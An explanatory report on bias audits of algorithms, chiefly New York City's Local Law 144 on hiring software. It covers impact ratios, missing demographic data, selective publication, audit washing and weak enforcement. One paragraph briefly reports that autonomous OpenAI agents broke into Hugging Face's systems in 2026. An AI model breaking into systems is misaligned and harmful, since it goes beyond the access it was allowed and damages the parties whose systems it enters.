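An auditor who wants to measure a disparity should usually bargain for more queries before asking for the code. This is largely because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone, and more queries make the estimate more precise. The standard error can be as high as 10 points with 50 queries per group, but is at most about 2 with 1,000 per group.

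That advice assumes the company answers honestly. In a second experiment, a dishonest company sometimes returned the model's answer to a different input. An auditor who saw only final answers could not detect this better than chance. An auditor with access to the model's raw score and all its internal layers ranked a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one about 70% of the time, averaged across the tests. Contractors who must rely on the company's answers therefore have a strong reason to ask for deeper access.

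These models had only five inputs, and the auditor always knew which group each case belonged to. Real auditors often don't know this, as the hip-fracture study showed. The result also concerns only the size of a disparity, not its cause.

A company can restrict an audit even after letting the auditors in. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigators were three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. That investigation concerned security, but a bias auditor could face the same terms.

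### Six recommendations and the case for accreditation

Costanza-Chock and colleagues made six recommendations, which their respondents supported to very different degrees.

| Recommendation | Support in the survey |
|---|---|
| Require independent audits against clear standards | 95% wanted mandatory audits (53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all); first of 13 priorities |
| Tell people when an algorithm makes decisions about them | Second of 13 priorities |
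| Require companies to disclose key findings | 82% in favour, split between key figures only (39%) and full code, methods and results (42%) |
| Consider real-world harm and set up standard incident reporting | Incident reporting came third of 13, but 35% of auditors did not use it or did not know of it |
| Involve the people whom a system is most likely to harm | 41% of auditors called this critical; only two people documented doing it |
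| Evaluate auditors formally and consider accrediting them | Accreditation was among the three lowest priorities; 75 respondents put it last |

Some respondents would gain paid work from mandatory audits, which makes the 95% support for them less persuasive, although most respondents had never carried out an audit. They also disagreed about whether a law should define an audit, as 47% wanted, or only set standards and guidelines, as 53% wanted. O'Sullivan feared that a loose requirement would attract dishonest firms, while O'Neil feared that a fixed definition would be too narrow.

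The third recommendation addresses the contractor's problem most directly. If the law requires every company to publish the main findings of its audits, a client cannot keep them secret by switching to a more obliging auditor.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues recommend considering accreditation even though about half their respondents ranked it last. Many auditors worried that their peers' work was not rigorous, and O'Neil feared that technically able but naive auditors could be misled by a company that wanted a narrow audit. Accreditation could exclude the worst work, but it could also become a formality or shut out researchers, journalists such as ProPublica's, and community groups, including people with direct experience of harmful systems.

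That last objection is strongest if every auditor needs a licence. A law could instead require accreditation only for audits that companies must commission, and leave everyone else free to investigate. The rubber-stamp problem is harder to solve. Only 7% of the auditors surveyed used a standard framework and tools, so an accrediting body would have had few agreed practices to examine.

Accreditation also needs someone to enforce it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. Brookings is less confident in the board as a model, because it has made little use of its powers and its effect on the market is uncertain.

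### Who should pay the auditor?

Accreditation would not stop a company from choosing and paying its own auditor. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that this has compromised auditors in other industries. The danger grows when an auditor also sells the company advice, which *Can AI be Auditable?* treats as a serious conflict of interest. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, expect traditional audit firms and venture capital to shape much of the market.

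In finance, reputation partly offsets the conflict of interest. Ernst & Young suffered badly for missing an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard. Brookings doubts that bias auditors face a similar risk, because algorithms harm scattered individuals who may never notice, and a company does not collapse when its software discriminates. Brookings proposes contract terms close to those of the pymetrics audit: the company should pay before it sees the results, the auditor should control publication, and the two should have no other financial relationship. These terms protect a single audit, but the auditor may still want the company to hire it again.

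Brundage and colleagues make the same point about future work. Their proposal concerns the safety and security of the most advanced AI systems, but much of it could also apply to bias audits. They want auditors to disclose their interests, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. To stay under 15%, a firm needs at least seven clients, which is hard when only a few companies build leading AI models. It should be easier for auditors of hiring software, which has many vendors.

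Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy could pay for audits. They found little evidence on how any of these arrangements perform and recommended none of them, asking instead for research and for progress by the end of 2026. Insurers look promising for safety audits because they lose money when an auditor understates a risk. They have less reason to pay for a demanding bias audit, since rejected applicants rarely have the hiring data they would need to win a discrimination case. A levy, with a regulator choosing the auditor, looks like a better fit for bias audits.

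Existing rules have gaps. AEF-1, a standard written by a group of AI evaluators, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. These gaps do not show that any evaluator has softened a finding. Bak-Coleman also argues that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure an evaluator. Changing who pays would not solve that problem, but a legal right of access would, where one exists.

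## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Nearly all respondents to the 2022 survey of auditors wanted this kind of mandate. The city enacted Local Law 144 in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of rule-making and two delays.

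### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, defines these as programs that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, and that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring or promotion. Software that screens applicants counts even if a person makes the final choice. Software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply is not covered, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

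Whether an employer needs an audit depends largely on the word "substantially". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets the test in three situations: the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives a software score 50% of the weight and an interview 30% therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same software but gives the score and the interview 40% each does not.

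That employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The vendor that built the tool has no such duty, partly because most vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction. An auditor is not independent if they work for the employer or vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. DCWP does not approve auditors. Because the employer or vendor commissions the audit, it is a second-party audit, although people often call it third-party.

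New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires the employer to publish a summary of the audit on its website, or link to one. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The employer must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool. Applicants may request another selection process, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the employer need not grant the request unless another law requires it.

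Local Law 144 sets no passing score and does not require employers to fix a biased tool. An employer could publish an audit showing that its tool rejects every Black applicant, keep using the tool, and still comply. The employer might well be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) does not enforce those laws and refers such complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights. DCWP can fine employers $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for breaking the audit and notice rules.

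### How the impact ratio works, and how it can mislead

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which the auditor calculates for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses that rule, but a ratio above or below the threshold does not settle whether an employer has discriminated.

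Applicants often decline to state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose ten more people had applied without giving their sex. If all ten were women and none advanced, the women's true rate would be 40/110, or 0.36, and the ratio would fall to 0.73. If all ten advanced instead, the rate would be 50/110, or 0.45, and the ratio would rise to 0.91. The published ratio would be 0.8 in both cases. Even one rejected woman among the ten would bring the true ratio below the 0.8 threshold, unless the other nine offset her effect on it.

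Gerchick and colleagues used this method on real audits. If a group had *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and the group of another *x* applicants was unknown, they calculated the group's lowest possible rate as *s*/(*a* + *x*) and its highest as (*s* + *x*)/(*a* + *x*), leaving the other groups' rates unchanged. They found that 83% of audits had missing data on sex or race, and that some had more unknown applicants than known ones. In audits that included the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8.

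That is close to a worst case, since the applicants whose demographics are unknown are unlikely to all belong to one group. The share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. Both figures show that many of the published ratios are too uncertain to rule out discrimination, though neither shows that the tools discriminated. Employers could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how many of the applicants with unknown demographics advanced, which the law does not require.

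When a tool gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no, the auditor counts the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of everyone in the sample. Employers rarely hire half of all applicants, so this can miss bias among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women take a test and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, which looks fair. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of them are men, the selection rates are 16% and 4% and the ratio is 0.25. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, including at the cut-offs that employers use.

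Auditors did not agree on how to calculate the ratio. Each group's rate should be divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison, for example when the group with the highest rate was very small. Choosing a comparison group with a lower rate raises every other group's ratio.

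### Why few employers published audits

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job seeker might. They searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired Cornell graduates, for up to 30 minutes each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

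The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no public audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. It might have sent its notices by email, or posted its audit where the students did not find it. But it might also be using a covered tool without an audit, or withholding an audit it received. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases, because they cannot see how much weight an employer gives to a score. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". When they contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York.

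The city chose the narrow definition deliberately. *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on 46 public comments on the city's draft rules and interviews with 16 auditors and other experts. Civil society groups had warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers exempt themselves, but the city kept the test, as industry groups wanted.

Employers also have a reason to hide a bad result. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is about $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. A published audit showing a low impact ratio could become evidence in such a case, so a lawyer may consider it safer to break the publication rule. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped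 using the tool.

In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios, about 2%, were below 0.8, although the paper also gives the share above 0.8 as 96%. Yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Selective publication would explain the difference, but the auditors were giving their impressions rather than a measured failure rate, and null compliance makes it impossible to calculate one from public records.

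Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports published between July 2023 and November 2024. Six researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the audits, because the city keeps no central register. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

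In this collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Each audit reports many ratios, which partly explains why this figure is so much higher than the earlier 2%. If 3% of ratios were below 0.8, independently of one another, and each audit reported 20, then 46% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none came from comparisons by sex alone.

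### Whose data do the audits use?

An auditor needs records from the tool, which the vendor often holds. The law places no duty on vendors, so even auditors hired to carry out a legally required audit have no legal right to those records. They and the employer have to persuade the vendor to cooperate. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the vendor was the "only adversarial" party in the process, and others said that nondisclosure agreements had blocked access to data.

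The rules also let auditors choose which records to use. One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could easily "pick rows that would give stellar results". DCWP forbids auditors from guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that some auditors still inferred both from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the US population is about half female. That assumption makes it impossible to measure how the tool treated the women who applied.

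Employers may also rely on pooled data from several companies that use the same tool, provided they contributed their own records or are using the tool for the first time. Pooling can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose an employer advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.6. Other employers using the tool advance 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. The pooled rates are 50% for men and 48% for women, and the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.96.

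Readers usually could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results, which they call "silent duplicates", in audits that different employers had posted as their own. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of HireVue's tools that probably included results from the same analyses. The rules may have allowed this, but an applicant to JetBlue learns little about JetBlue's own hiring from such an audit.

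Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and DCWP has set no requirements for that data. About 16% of the reports used test data. At least one auditor filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, and another used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Random scores contain no information about how the tool treats applicants, so auditing them could not have revealed bias in the tool.

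### Independence and audit washing

Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed prepared companies for an audit, some carried out the audit and wrote the report, some advised clients on how to reduce bias, and some certified that an audit had followed a proper method. Several did more than one of these jobs. In US financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the same client, but DCWP's guide has no such explicit ban. One interviewee argued that working closely with clients improved their record-keeping and so produced a better audit. Two others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice.

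Some companies went further and had another of their own departments do the audit, arguing that it was independent enough. DCWP's guide plainly rules this out. The interviewees said the law did bring some benefits by prompting clients to document their systems and discuss the risks. One compared the law to a "first pancake", which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

The greater danger is audit washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look credible when nobody has properly examined it. Early news coverage suggested that companies would have to prove their software was free of racism and sexism, but the law never required this. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that claimed its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not show how many applicants were in each group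 or whether any data were missing. Another report, based entirely on test data, coloured every result green. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed anyone.

Local Law 144 requires only a few calculations for sex and race. It does not cover age or disability, or what human recruiters do with the tool's output. An audit limited to the required calculations can comply fully with the law, but claiming that it shows a tool to be unbiased is misleading.

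### How the city enforced the law

DCWP enforces the law, but its commissioner at the time, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the work (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described an "education-first" approach and said that DCWP had received few complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years that made the lack of complaints look much less reassuring. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, to report problems with hiring tools. According to DLA Piper, 75% of these calls were misdirected and never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer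 that was supposedly breaking the law. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits, including the ones with the silent duplicates.

The Comptroller also checked DCWP's review of 32 companies with published audits. DCWP had identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of auditors, the data used and the way results were posted. These were not confirmed violations, and one company could account for several. The comparison doesn't cover employers that had posted no audit.

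DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and sometimes ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Complaints alone are unlikely to uncover many violations, because a rejected applicant seldom knows how an employer used a score.

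The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money. Levine told the City Council in May that DCWP had an authorised staff of 561, its highest ever, although only 409 of those posts were filled (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). He listed actions against delivery apps, restaurants and a used car dealer, but none under Local Law 144. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) warned clients to expect more aggressive investigations and advised them to list their automated hiring tools.

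New legislation has so far focused on studying the problem and adding oversight. *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a report on how algorithmic tools affect employees. *NYC Council Introduction 919*, a bill introduced in May 2026, would create an AI oversight office within DCWP to receive complaints and recommend enforcement, but it was still in committee in June.

Because Local Law 144 does not itself forbid biased tools, its effect also depends on the strength of discrimination law. The Trump administration has tried to narrow federal protection against disparate impact. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including New York, replied in *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that employers remain liable for unjustified disparate impact. If federal agencies bring fewer cases, a published audit will matter mainly to state and city officials and to private lawyers.

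### Audits of online platforms and DNA software

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also requires companies to commission audits, but unlike New York's law, it requires them to respond to the results. Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and a firm that has recently sold related services to the platform cannot do the audit. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform must make the recommended changes or explain in writing why it will not.

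Even so, a platform can meet its legal duties without anyone finding out whether its feed treats groups differently, because many of those duties concern procedure, such as assessing risks and taking reasonable steps to reduce them. The DSA's definitions can also leave gaps. For example, an auditor who checked only the ban on targeting minors with adverts could pass TikTok without examining the creators' promotions that the DSA does not count as advertising.

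Software for analysing DNA raises a similar problem, but about accuracy rather than bias. When a crime-scene sample contains DNA from several people, forensic laboratories use the software to estimate how much more likely the evidence would be if a suspect had contributed to the mixture than if they had not. Laboratories validate it on mixtures from known contributors. But in a 2021 draft review, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliable such methods are. If a laboratory tested the software mostly on clearer samples from two people, a court may be unsure whether it works on a faint mixture from four, even if the laboratory followed its profession's validation guidelines.
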